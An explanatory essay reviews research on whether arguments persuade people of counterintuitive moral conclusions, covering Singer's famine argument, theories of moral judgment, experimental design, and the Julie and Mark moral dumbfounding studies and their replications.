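# Whether arguments can move people toward counterintuitive moral conclusions

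## What the question asks and how moral persuasion is measured

A counterintuitive moral conclusion is a moral verdict that most people in an audience reject on first hearing. Moral philosophers argue for such verdicts fairly often, usually by starting from something the audience already believes and arguing that it leads to an unwelcome conclusion. Whether these arguments change anyone's mind is a separate question from whether they are sound, and researchers have studied it with interviews, survey experiments, field trials and, lately, conversations between people and AI systems. To interpret the results, readers need to know what logic requires of a person who meets a good argument, what the main theories of moral judgment predict, and what an experimenter has to compare before crediting an argument with a change of view.

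The best-known example concerns famine. In November 1971, with millions of refugees from East Bengal short of food and shelter, the philosopher Peter Singer wrote an essay arguing that people in rich countries do wrong when they buy things they do not need instead of giving the money to relief. The full text is on Giving What We Can's page *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, Giving What We Can being an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in means muddy clothes, and almost everyone agrees that one must wade in. In the form that Singer later gave it in the book *The Life You Can Save* (2009), the argument built on this case runs roughly as follows:

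1. Suffering and death from hunger, exposure and untreated illness are bad.
2. It is wrong to let something bad happen when you could prevent it without giving up anything nearly as important.
3. By giving to aid agencies you can prevent such suffering and death, without giving up anything nearly as important.
4. So if you do not give to aid agencies, you are doing something wrong.

The 1971 essay has two versions of the principle in premise 2. The strong version excuses a person from helping only if it would mean sacrificing something of comparable moral importance, while the weak version excuses them if it would mean sacrificing anything morally significant. Singer thinks the weak version is enough, because new clothes bought for their looks have no moral significance. Under both versions, a stranger ten thousand miles away counts as much as a neighbour's child, and other people's failure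 to help excuses no one. Famine relief therefore becomes a duty rather than charity, which is good to give but not wrong to withhold. Singer expected readers to find this too drastic, and replied that unless they could reject the principle or fault the reasoning, "the conclusion must stand, however strange it appears".

Timmerman writes in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015) that most philosophers, including ethicists, still reject it. Many of them, Timmerman adds, never engage with the argument and simply think that morality cannot be so demanding.

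### Why a valid argument does not compel

An argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Validity alone does not settle whether a reader should accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Someone who finds the conclusion incredible can take that as evidence that at least one premise is false.

Timmerman argues against premise 2 with a variant of Singer's pond case. Hackers are draining $200 from Lisa's bank account every five minutes, and will continue until she walks into the bank. On the way she passes hundreds of ponds, each with a drowning child she could save in about five minutes. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life. Under premise 2, Lisa may never stop saving children early enough to afford an evening at the theatre. Timmerman thinks common sense allows her at least one such evening in eighty years, and if so, premise 2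 is false. On this account, the original case persuades because readers picture a single emergency, whereas the chance to give to aid agencies never ends. Singer could answer that intuitions about such cases are unreliable, but then he could not rely on the intuition about the original pond either. Even without premise 2, Timmerman is inclined to think that Lisa must save a great many children.

Whether the argument is valid is also disputed. Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, points out that donating is only one way to prevent suffering. A person could also volunteer, campaign for better economic policy or help directly, so the three premises can be true even if someone who never donates does nothing wrong. The version in Singer's textbook *Practical Ethics* avoids this problem. It argues that extreme poverty is bad, that we ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without a comparable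 sacrifice, and that we can prevent some extreme poverty without such a sacrifice, so we ought to prevent some of it. Luczak accepts this version as valid once one adds the premise that extreme poverty exists. But its conclusion is much milder, and plenty of people would probably agree to it on first hearing. A reader who balks at the famous version may therefore have noticed a flaw in it, even if they can't say what the flaw is.

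How tightly does a valid argument bind a reader who is unsure of its premises? Here there is an exact answer. Let the doubt about a statement be one minus its probability. The doubt about the conclusion can then never exceed the summed doubts about the premises:

1 − P(C) ≤ Σ(1 − P(premise))

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the theorem to Suppes, who published it in 1966, and its development to the logician Ernest Adams. In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), the philosopher Dorothy Edgington proves it without algebra. She uses a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Their combined length is 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in the box. If the lengths stand for the probabilities of two premises, the overlap is the probability that both are true. A conclusion that follows from the premises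 is at least that probable.

If a reader gives each of the three premises of a valid argument a probability of 0.9, the doubts add up to 0.3, so the conclusion must get at least 0.7. A reader who gives the conclusion only 0.1 is inconsistent and has to change at least one of these probabilities. Raising the conclusion to 0.7 would restore consistency, but so would lowering each premise to 0.7, because the doubts would then add up to 0.9, just enough for the conclusion to stay at 0.1. For example, there could be ten equally likely cases. Only the first premise is false in three of them, only the second in another three, and only the third in three more, while all the premises are true in the tenth. If the conclusion is true only in the tenth case, each premise has a probability of 0.7 and the conclusion has 0.1. A reader who lowers each premise only to 0.8 must give the conclusion at least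 0.4.

A reader doesn't have to spread the doubt evenly across the premises. Hardly anyone would lower their confidence that starvation is bad to 0.7. A reader who holds that premise at 0.99 needs another 0.89 of doubt from the other two, and can get it by holding the principle at 0.3 and the claim about aid at 0.81. The rule constrains the conclusion less when an argument has many premises. If ten premises are each held at 0.9, their doubts sum to 1, so the rule allows any level of confidence in the conclusion.

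A researcher who asks only about the conclusion will record a reader as unmoved even when the argument lowered the reader's confidence in every premise from 0.9 to 0.7, the opposite of what its author wanted. Asking about the premises before and after the reader sees the argument would reveal this change.

### What four theories predict

Logic leaves the choice open, so what people actually do is a matter for psychology, and the psychologists disagree.

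The social intuitionist model, which Jonathan Haidt proposed in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001), gives argument the smallest role. In this model, a moral intuition, meaning a verdict that comes to mind quickly and without conscious steps of reasoning, usually causes the judgment, and reasoning follows to defend it. This is how Haidt explains moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral verdict while admitting that they have no reason for it. The model includes two ways for people to persuade each other. Through the "reasoned persuasion" link, one person's arguments can affect another's judgment, but mainly by triggering new, emotionally charged intuitions rather than by their logical force. The "social persuasion" link requires no argument, because the mere fact that friends and allies hold a view pulls a person towards it, sometimes only in outward conformity and sometimes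 in private belief as well.

Haidt also allows for solitary reasoning. People can call up a competing intuition by imagining themselves in someone else's place. They can also override an intuition by logic alone, though Haidt expects this to be rare and to require a weak intuition and spare mental capacity. If the intuition is strong, the person ends up with a "dual attitude", stating the reasoned verdict while the old one persists. The model implies that Singer's pond example persuades readers and that his numbered premises add very little. A friend who already gives away a tenth of their salary might persuade them more than either.

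Joshua Greene's dual-process theory distinguishes automatic from controlled moral thinking. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) compared the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings, which are efficient but inflexible, and a manual mode, which is flexible but inefficient. More boldly, the theory predicts that controlled thinking favours utilitarian judgments, which aim for the best total outcome, while automatic emotion favours deontological judgments, which follow a rule or duty even when the total outcome is worse. Psychologists test this prediction mostly on sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. The lecture notes *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition* quote Greene's 2015 statement of the prediction, and their title indicates that the lecturer considers the evidence mixed.

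If Greene is right, reflection should make people more likely to accept Singer's conclusion, which rests on weighing lives against shoes, but not an equally counterintuitive conclusion that puts a duty above the total good. Greene (2023), in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, now accepts a critic's case that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but still holds, mainly on evidence from brain lesions, that two distinct processes produce the conflict. After that concession, giving people more time to answer looks like a poor test of the theory.

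According to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, reasoning is for use between people. People are biased when they produce arguments but rather better at evaluating other people's, so more debate brings better results, as Mercier put it in a 2016 review. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of their book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber apply this theory to morals and predict that good reasons should carry some weight without overwhelming every other concern. A person may have a sound intuition that is hard to put into words, or may trust experts who could answer an argument that the person cannot. For example, someone who loses an argument about climate change to a well-prepared sceptic is not necessarily irrational to keep the same opinion. Mercier and Sperber also suspect that argument changes most moral beliefs more easily than it changes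 gut feelings about incest.

Their best example involves nine-year-olds. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen told children about one boy who accidentally breaks six cups when he opens a door, and another who breaks one cup while climbing up to take sweets. Asked which boy was naughtier, most of the children chose the first. When pairs who disagreed talked it over, they were five times more likely to settle on the second. This adult answer was a counterintuitive moral conclusion to the children, and discussion favoured it. But every adult around them shared that answer and nobody found it disgusting, so the result is only a hopeful sign for Singer.

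May (2019), a rationalist, argues in *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* that intuitions are themselves often the product of quick, unconscious inference about how much harm an act caused and whether the agent intended it. Emotions matter because they direct attention and so change what a person infers. Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a kind of moral reasoning they call consistency reasoning, in which someone notices that they have judged two cases differently despite seeing no morally relevant difference between them, and revises the less tenable verdict. Singer's argument closely follows this pattern. May remarks that everyone can agree that mere distance from a person one could easily help is morally irrelevant. If research showed that people deny a duty to refugees abroad mainly because of distance, that finding would undermine their view, though May is not sure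 research would show this. Kumar and May (2023), in *Why Bother with Political Arguments?*, add that moral reasoning drives progress when it comes from mutual trust and respect.

The evidence for consistency reasoning is thinner than its defenders suggest. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024), a paper in *Philosophical Explorations*, traces Campbell and Kumar's evidence to three studies of the order in which people read dilemmas. None of the three was designed to test consistency reasoning, and their results have other possible explanations.

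Some findings would fit nearly every theory. May imagines someone who watches a harrowing film and comes to think that a country ought to take in Syrian refugees. Haidt can call this a new intuition, and May can call it an inference from facts the viewer had overlooked until the film drew attention to them. A better test would compare two equally vivid messages that reach the same conclusion, one with good reasons and one with bad. Mercier and Sperber and the rationalists have to expect the message with good reasons to be more persuasive, while Haidt has much less cause to expect this.

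### Outcomes, causes and comparison groups

"Changing someone's mind" covers at least three outcomes. The easiest to record is the stated verdict, the answer a person gives right after reading. A lasting attitude is one the person still holds weeks later, preferably when asked by someone else. Behaviour is what the person then does, such as how they spend money or what they eat for lunch. One of these can change without the others. Haidt notes that making people search for reasons can shift their attitudes temporarily, so an answer given minutes after an argument is weak evidence of lasting change. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, measured two of the three separately, asking students what they thought about eating meat and collecting their receipts from campus restaurants.

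The causes also come in three kinds, and only the first depends on the quality of the argument. In persuasion by reasons, people change their view because they have weighed the considerations offered and found them good. In deference, they adopt a view because an adviser holds it, whatever reasons the adviser gives. They may defer to a priest, a professor or an AI system. The third cause is pressure to please the experimenter. Participants who have just read a page in favour of giving to charity can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and many will give it.

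An experimenter can separate these causes by choosing what the other groups read. Suppose the experimenter randomly assigns people to four groups, then asks them to rate their agreement with Singer's conclusion from 0 to 100. The scores here are invented.

| What the group reads | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| No message | 30 |
| A weak argument, unsigned | 34 |
| A strong argument, unsigned | 44 |
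| A bare recommendation from a named adviser | 41 |

The strong argument beats no message by 14 points. Headlines would most likely report this figure, but it combines the effect of the reasons with the wish to please the researcher. The weak argument reveals the researcher's hopes just as plainly but offers poor reasons, so its 4-point lead over no message roughly measures the pressure to please. The strong argument's better reasons account for the other 10 points. The adviser's bare recommendation, which states a verdict without giving a reason, beats no message by 11 points. Subtracting the 4 points for pressure to please leaves about 7 for deference to the adviser.

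The subtraction depends on assumptions. A very bad argument can annoy readers and push them the other way, which makes the strong argument look more effective than it is. When a named adviser makes the argument, readers may be deferring to the name, so the unsigned weak argument is the wrong baseline. The fair comparison is the same adviser's recommendation without reasons, and any further effect of the full argument is due to the reasons. Studies seldom include all of these groups. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had a good control group, students who studied charitable giving instead of meat, but their students read an article, could watch a video and then met for a discussion, so the researchers could not tell which part of the teaching had mattered.

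### Effect size and regression to the mean

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results to an effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. In the invented experiment, the strong argument beat the weak one by 10 points. If the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In an audience split between firm believers and deniers, the standard deviation might be 40, and the same 10 points would give a d of only 0.25.

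A d of 0.5 is easy to overrate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random reader of the strong argument agrees more than a random reader of the weak one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The share of people above the midpoint of the scale rises from about 21 per cent with the weak argument to about 38 per cent with the strong one, so most readers of the strong argument still reject the conclusion. The average also doesn't show who moved. A ten-point difference could mean that everyone shifted slightly, or that one reader in six moved by 60 points and the rest didn't move, which are very different results if the question is whether people accept an unwelcome conclusion. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* makes a similar criticism of one of the studies behind consistency reasoning, in which the order of two dilemmas moved ratings by half a point on a seven-point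 scale, a far smaller change than giving up the belief that slavery is just.

Regression to the mean is a different problem, because it produces change without persuasion. People's answers to moral questions vary from day to day. Suppose everyone in a group has a settled view of 30 on the 100-point scale, but on any given day is equally likely to answer 20 or 40. A researcher selects the people who answered 20, taking them to be the stubborn ones, and asks them again a week later. Half now answer 20 and half answer 40, so their average has risen from 20 to 30 even though nobody argued with them.

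Real people differ in their settled views, so their scores move only part of the way back to the average. If the average and spread stay the same between two rounds whose scores have a correlation of r, the expected second score is the average plus r times the first score minus the average, or average + r × (first score − average). With an average of 40 and an r of 0.7, people who scored 10 the first time should score about 40 + 0.7 × (10 − 40) = 19 the second time.

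Research on counterintuitive conclusions is especially prone to this mistake because researchers most want to study people who reject the conclusion, and recruiting them means selecting people with low scores. Researchers can avoid the mistake by selecting these people first, then randomly assigning some to receive the argument and others to receive no message. If scores rise from 10 to 25 in the argument group and from 10 to 19 in the no-message group, the argument accounts for 6 of the 15 points.

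## Studies of harmless taboo violations

Julie and Mark are brother and sister, both at college, and are travelling together in France for the summer. One night, in a cabin near the beach, they decide it would be interesting and fun to have sex. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark uses a condom as well. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Was it OK for them to have sex?

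The story describes a harmless taboo violation, in which someone breaks a strong norm and, by stipulation, nobody gets hurt. Most people who hear it say that the siblings did wrong, so the conclusion that they did nothing wrong is counterintuitive. A short argument for that conclusion is that nobody was hurt, both siblings consented, and an act isn't wrong if it hurts nobody and everyone involved consents to it. Researchers have been trying versions of this argument on people since 2000.

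### The original interviews

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) had an interviewer read the story to students at the University of Virginia and then play devil's advocate. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the two forms of contraception. If a student said that the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that no harm had come to them. If a student appealed to disgust, the interviewer replied that an act can be disgusting without being wrong. Many students ran out of reasons and said that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

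At the start of the interview, 20 per cent of the students said that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. If nobody moved the other way, about one in seven of the students who had condemned the siblings changed their minds within a single interview, which is quite a lot for a judgement about incest. Yet Haidt's readers mostly remember the 68 per cent who were not persuaded, and the study became the classic evidence that argument fails against a strong intuition.

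The study is too small to support either reading. It had about 30 participants, so the rise of 12 points comes to roughly four people. Even if only four people changed their answers and nobody moved back, the result could easily be chance, because four people who were equally likely to move either way would all move in the same direction one time in eight. McHugh (2018) notes in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!* that the study never appeared in peer-reviewed form, although several theories of moral judgment rely on it. The study also cannot separate the effect of the argument from the wish to end an awkward conversation, because the published figures include no group that answered twice without a devil's advocate in between.

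The 68 per cent figure is also a poor estimate of how many people were dumbfounded, because it includes everyone who kept the verdict, including anyone who kept it for a reason the interviewer had failed to refute.

### Whether people believe the story

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people had reasons for condemning the pair. They compared the case with an office worker who eats only dolphin-free tuna and turns down a tin that a colleague assures her is dolphin-free. Her refusal is unreasonable only if she believes him and has no other objection, such as a rule against accepting gifts at work. Similarly, people lack a reason for condemning Julie and Mark only if they believe that nobody was or will be hurt and that breaking a norm is fine when nobody is hurt.

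Royzman and colleagues asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable they found parts of the story about the siblings. The students accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (an average of 83). They doubted that the siblings would never do it again (37), that the relationship would not suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them (20). Every student gave at least one of these a rating of 40 or less.

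The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. This time the students could choose their reasons from a printed list and add their own. The interviewer recited the usual points about consent, contraception and secrecy, and added that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 students who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the option that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

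When the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them, all 21 said no, although their earlier answers had looked like textbook dumbfounding. The researchers pointed out to 17 of them that this answer conflicted with abandoning their reasons, and all 17 agreed that they should not have done so. The interview had hardly any effect on what they believed, though it changed what they were willing to say. Most explained that they had felt pressure to abandon their reasons, or had assumed that they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be hurt.

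The students' resistance to the counterargument therefore looks less like a failure of reasoning, because they rejected the interviewer's premise that nobody was or will be hurt. Although the story is made up and its author decides the facts, people bring what they know about families to a story about a family, and an interviewer who repeats the stipulation gives them no new grounds for believing it.

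In a third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who had no reason for condemning the siblings. They asked 53 students for a verdict and, four weeks later, asked whether the act was harmless and whether harmless norm-breaking is acceptable. Someone who answers yes to both has no grounds for condemning the siblings. Only 14 students did, and four of them had condemned the siblings, compared with 32 of the other 39. Among all 53, condemnation correlated at 0.30 with physical disgust and at 0.60 with the belief that the relationship would suffer, and once the researchers controlled for that belief, disgust no longer predicted the verdict.

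The researchers interviewed the four students whose answers conflicted. One woman withdrew her verdict. Another kept hers and gave up the principle that harmless acts are acceptable. One man said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The last man admitted the inconsistency but did not resolve it, which made him the only dumbfounded person among the 53. Four cases prove little, but the two women show both ways a person can respond to a valid argument, by accepting its conclusion or by rejecting a premise.

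One weakness is that the belief in harm could result from the verdict. Royzman and colleagues accept that people who see an act as wrong may quickly infer that it must have hurt someone, but they answer that a sincere belief in harm is still a reason, wherever it came from. That is a fair defence against the charge of dumbfounding, but the belief's origin matters a great deal for persuasion. If people think Julie and Mark will suffer because they already think they did wrong, then a good argument that the siblings will be fine may have little effect on the verdict.

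### Risk, disgust and a small experimental effect

A person can believe the story and still have a reason to condemn the siblings. Most people condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because the driver risked other people's lives and was lucky. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) argues that Julie and Mark likewise took a risk and were lucky. The devil's advocate's reply that no harm was done does not answer this objection, since Julie and Mark could not have known the outcome beforehand.

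To test the idea, Stanley and colleagues made Julie and Mark first cousins, so that the ratings would not all cluster at the condemning end of the scale. They asked 238 people online how likely it was that the act could have had harmful consequences, and then how wrong it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.64. For a second story, in which a laboratory assistant cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse, the correlation was 0.42. In later samples, the correlations ranged from 0.54 to 0.63 across these two stories and four new ones, including one about a man who has sex with a dead coyote.

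These correlations are weaker support for the theory than they look. In the later samples the researchers also asked how disgusted people felt, and disgust predicted the verdict better than perceived risk did in five of the six stories. For Julie and Mark, the correlation with wrongness was 0.80 for disgust and 0.61 for risk, while disgust and risk correlated with each other at 0.66. From these three numbers one can work out how closely risk and wrongness go together among people who feel equally disgusted:

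(0.61 − 0.80 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.66²)) ≈ 0.18

The same calculation for disgust, among people who see equal risk, gives about 0.67. Disgust is therefore the main predictor in these data, the reverse of what Royzman and colleagues found. The conflict may arise because the two teams measured disgust differently. Royzman and colleagues used an index of physical revulsion, whereas Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they felt, and people also say "disgusted" when they only mean that they disapprove. If participants did so here, the 0.80 is partly a correlation between two ways of expressing the same verdict.

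Correlations can't settle the matter, and Stanley and colleagues then ran an experiment. They randomly assigned people to read one of two lists after the story. One list gave three ways the act could have done harm: the contraception could have failed, the relationship could have suffered, or family and friends could have found out. The other gave three irrelevant ways events could have differed, such as the cousins being in Switzerland. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, people gave the act an average rating of 5.04 after the list of harms and 4.57 after the irrelevant list (d = 0.23). For the story about the laboratory assistant, d was 0.29.

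This is decent evidence that a consideration can slightly change people's verdicts on a taboo. But the list of harms moved people towards the verdict most people already favour for such acts, which should be much easier than moving them away from it. Readers of the list could probably also guess what result the researchers were looking for.

### Counting the dumbfounded again

McHugh's 2018 thesis includes three studies that produced dumbfounding in the laboratory. McHugh, McGann and colleagues reply to the critics more fully in *Reasons or Rationalisations*. Their main objection is that people may endorse a reason that had no part in their decision. Suppose Pat doesn't want to go swimming because drying off and getting changed is too much effort. John adds that the beach will be packed because there is a surfing competition on, and Pat says "exactly!", but Pat had already decided without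 that reason. Similarly, people who tick a box saying that Julie and Mark's relationship will suffer may have condemned the siblings before thinking of that.

McHugh and colleagues also argue that the point about social pressure applies to Royzman and colleagues' own study. Before the final interviews, Royzman and colleagues had four candidates for dumbfounding among their 53 students. They reduced the four to one by calling them back and showing them that their answers conflicted, which McHugh and colleagues say puts people under pressure to look consistent.

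In three online studies with 723 participants in all, McHugh and colleagues asked people to rate the siblings' behaviour and explain their rating, then showed them counterarguments. They then told participants that nobody was harmed and asked how the behaviour could be wrong. People could answer that there was nothing wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted the last answer as dumbfounding, and 129 people (18 per cent) chose it.

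How many of them really lacked a reason depends on who is excluded. Royzman and colleagues' strict rule excludes everyone who doubts that the act was harmless or thinks that breaking a norm is wrong in itself. That leaves 118 people, of whom 11 gave the dumbfounded answer. Those 11 are 9 per cent of the people who remain but only 1.5 per cent of all participants, close to the one in 53 that Royzman and colleagues reported. McHugh and colleagues prefer to exclude people only if they also mentioned the reason in their own words and, in the later studies, applied the harm principle consistently elsewhere. Under the loosest version of the rule in each study, 87 people were dumbfounded, or 12 per cent of all participants.

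Both rules have some merit. In favour of the looser one, 98 of the 183 people who said there was nothing wrong with the act also endorsed one of the beliefs that supposedly give people grounds to condemn it, so endorsing such a belief doesn't settle a person's verdict. But the test of consistency is too crude. It was based on whether people also object to boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general, and only one of the 111 people in the second study passed. Someone can think it acceptable for boxers to risk concussion and still think that siblings shouldn't risk their relationship. The true figure for this story is probably between 1.5 and 12 per cent, far below 68 per cent.

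For the question of persuasion, the more useful numbers are the verdicts before and after the counterarguments.

| Study | People | Condemned the act before | Condemned it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Björklund and colleagues | about 30 | 80% | 68% |
| Royzman and colleagues, interviews | 28 | 75% | 75% |
| McHugh and colleagues, first study | 110 | 79% | 78% |
| McHugh and colleagues, second study | 111 | 71% | 60% |
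| McHugh and colleagues, third study | 502 | 75% | 71% |

Of the 545 people in the three online studies who initially called the act wrong, 41 no longer did after reading the counterarguments. Six people moved the other way. Most of the 41 moved only to the neutral midpoint of the scale, and seven called the act right. The average rating rose by between 0.08 and 0.16 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Nobody rated the story twice without reading the counterarguments, so regression to the mean may explain some of the 41 changes.

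The counterarguments were also limited, because they attacked people's reasons for condemning the siblings but offered little positive case for the act. Defeating people's stated reasons is an indirect way to change their minds, since they may have other reasons. The choice of taboo matters too. When Royzman and colleagues gave 26 students a story about a woman who cuts up an old American flag to clean her bathroom, only 27 per cent called it morally wrong, and those who did could give a reason, such as respect for a national symbol. Incest is close to a worst case for argument, as Mercier and Sperber suspected, so failure to change minds about it is weak evidence that argument would fail on less visceral subjects such as famine relief.

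### Strong and weak arguments

Unlike these studies, the second of two experiments that Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene published in 2012 varied how strong the argument was. They gave 142 people from a Harvard participant pool the Julie and Mark story, followed by either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings' behaviour was acceptable. Half rated the behaviour straight away, while the other half first had two minutes to think.

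The strong argument tries to explain the reader's disgust away:

1. For most of human evolution there was no effective contraception, so siblings who slept together might conceive a child.
2. Such a child would have had a lower chance of surviving, and disgust at incest probably evolved to prevent such births.
3. Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception, so the evolutionary reason for the disgust is absent in their case.
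4. So any disgust one feels about their case is not enough to justify judging it wrong.

The weak argument is that brothers and sisters love each other and sex is the ultimate expression of love, so more sex between siblings would mean more love in the world. It also includes the claims that siblings wouldn't be sexually compatible if they weren't meant to have sex, and that those who don't want to "should at least try it once".

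Paxton, Ungar and Greene found that the strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one among people who had two minutes to think, but that it made no difference which argument people had read if they answered immediately. This is what one would expect if reasons can persuade people only when they stop to reflect, and it fits Greene's dual-process theory well. The interaction between argument strength and time to think had a partial η² of 0.04, meaning it accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

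With 142 people in four roughly equal groups, that result implies that the delay widened the gap between the two arguments by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. In a study this size, the gap had to widen by about two thirds of a standard deviation to be statistically significant, and small studies that can only detect large effects tend to overestimate the effects they find.

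Herec, Sýkora and colleagues, in *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, repeated the experiment as a project for a methodology course at Masaryk University in Brno. They preregistered it, recording their hypothesis and plan before collecting the data. They translated the story and both arguments into Czech, and 347 students answered on their phones after lectures. The averages below are on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

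| Time to think | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 |

The strong argument's lead was 0.15 points without the delay and 0.14 points with it, so the delay did not widen the gap. Given the sample size, these data make a widening of more than about 0.4 standard deviations, half of what the original result implied, unlikely. The strong argument's lead, a d of about 0.1, was not statistically significant either, but the sample was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from zero.

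The published article, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), adds a second preregistered replication with 717 Czech students. This time the strong argument did significantly better than the weak one, though by a very small amount. The two-minute delay again made no difference to the gap. The two replications agree more than the difference in significance suggests, because an effect too small to show up reliably among 347 people can show up among 717.

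Herec and colleagues think it most likely that the interaction isn't general and appeared in the original study because of its particular sample. Their students found the incest much less acceptable than the Harvard participants had, and they suggest that the Harvard group may have been more liberal or more intellectually able. Some of this is plausible. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* (2014) reports links between a disposition to reflect and the moral condemnation of such acts, and these links persist after allowing for politics, education and several other traits. But nobody has shown that the interaction reappears in a liberal or reflective sample. Until someone does, the simpler explanation is that the original result was a fluke or a large overestimate. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also records a failed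 attempt to repeat the main result of the 2012 article's other experiment, which tested prompts to reflect.

In the first replication, 226 of the 347 Czech students chose one of the bottom two points of the scale. Ratings that low would be hard for a weak argument to reduce further, but they leave plenty of room for a strong argument to raise them. A more serious worry is that students sitting near their classmates in a lecture hall may not want to call incest acceptable, even on a phone, although the researchers spaced them out. The students may also have done very little thinking in two minutes in front of a phone screen. The researchers did not ask them to justify their ratings, and recommend that future studies do so.

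Another explanation is that the strong argument addresses disgust and the worry about inbreeding, but not emotional harm. In the interviews by Royzman and colleagues, 12 of the 21 students who condemned the siblings cited the possibility of emotional or psychological harm to them, while eight cited inbreeding. A reader who objects that the siblings could have wrecked their relationship can agree with all four steps and still condemn the act. The argument also concludes only that disgust isn't a good enough reason to call the act wrong, not that the act was acceptable. The weak argument, though bad, does conclude that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong.

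Comparing the two arguments should cancel out any pressure to please the researcher, an advantage over the interviews. But no group read the story without an argument, so the small lead in the second replication could mean that the strong argument persuaded a few people or that the advice to try incest once annoyed a few.

### Prior belief and perceived argument quality

Paxton, Ungar and Greene decided which argument was the strong one, but readers may disagree, perhaps because of what they already believed. The psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann found that people's judgments of how good an argument is depend more on their prior belief in its claim than on the argument's actual quality. Someone who is sure that incest is always wrong may therefore think both arguments are bad, including the one the researchers considered strong. Stanley and colleagues describe a similar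 pattern in earlier work on moral dilemmas, in which people rarely changed their minds after weighing reasons against their first decision and ended up more confident in it.

A reader who finds a conclusion incredible has a fair reason to look harder for a false premise, and looking harder need not be bias. But the reader makes a mistake if they count the same doubt twice.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reader then meets an argument that, judged on its own merits, should multiply those odds by four. The new odds are 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31 per cent. This figure already takes the low starting probability into account. If the reader also marks the argument down because its conclusion seems unlikely, and multiplies the odds by only two, the probability rises to only about 18 per cent, and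 if the reader dismisses the argument, it stays at 10 per cent.

In all three cases the reader would still say that the siblings did wrong. A study that asks only for a yes or no would miss the difference between the cases. A seven-point scale of acceptability might also miss it, because a person can become much less sure that an act is wrong and still think it would be just as serious if it were. The Czech replications therefore show that a better argument barely changed how acceptable students said the act was, but not whether it made them less certain that the act was wrong.

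## Experiments that use counterexamples, paired cases and prompts to reflect

In the Julie and Mark studies, participants heard arguments from an interviewer or read them on a printed page. Other experimenters offer little or no argument and bring out a conflict between judgments people already hold. For example, most people agree that one should save as many lives as possible in an emergency, but most also think a surgeon must not kill one patient to give the organs to five others who would otherwise die. Anyone who notices the conflict has to weaken the principle or change their verdict about the surgeon.

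When a moral principle conflicts with a verdict on a case, generalists usually keep the principle, while particularists usually keep the verdict. Lerner (2013) argues against generalism on the ground that people often accept false generalisations. Many people agree that all ducks lay eggs, for instance, although male ducks don't. If people accept moral principles just as loosely, their agreement is poor evidence that the principles are true. An argument from a principle to a counterintuitive conclusion works only on people who keep the principle, so it matters whether people actually do.

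### A counterexample to a principle

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked 195 people online to judge six short stories. About half read the transplant case last, and the rest ended with a story that had no moral content. Everyone then rated on a slider how much they agreed that, in life-or-death situations, one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Nobody pointed out to those who had read the transplant case that it conflicted with this principle. Only 67 people came back about six hours later to rate the principle again. Among them, those who had read the transplant case agreed with it less than the others did, both at first (d = 0.79) and after the delay (d = 0.59).

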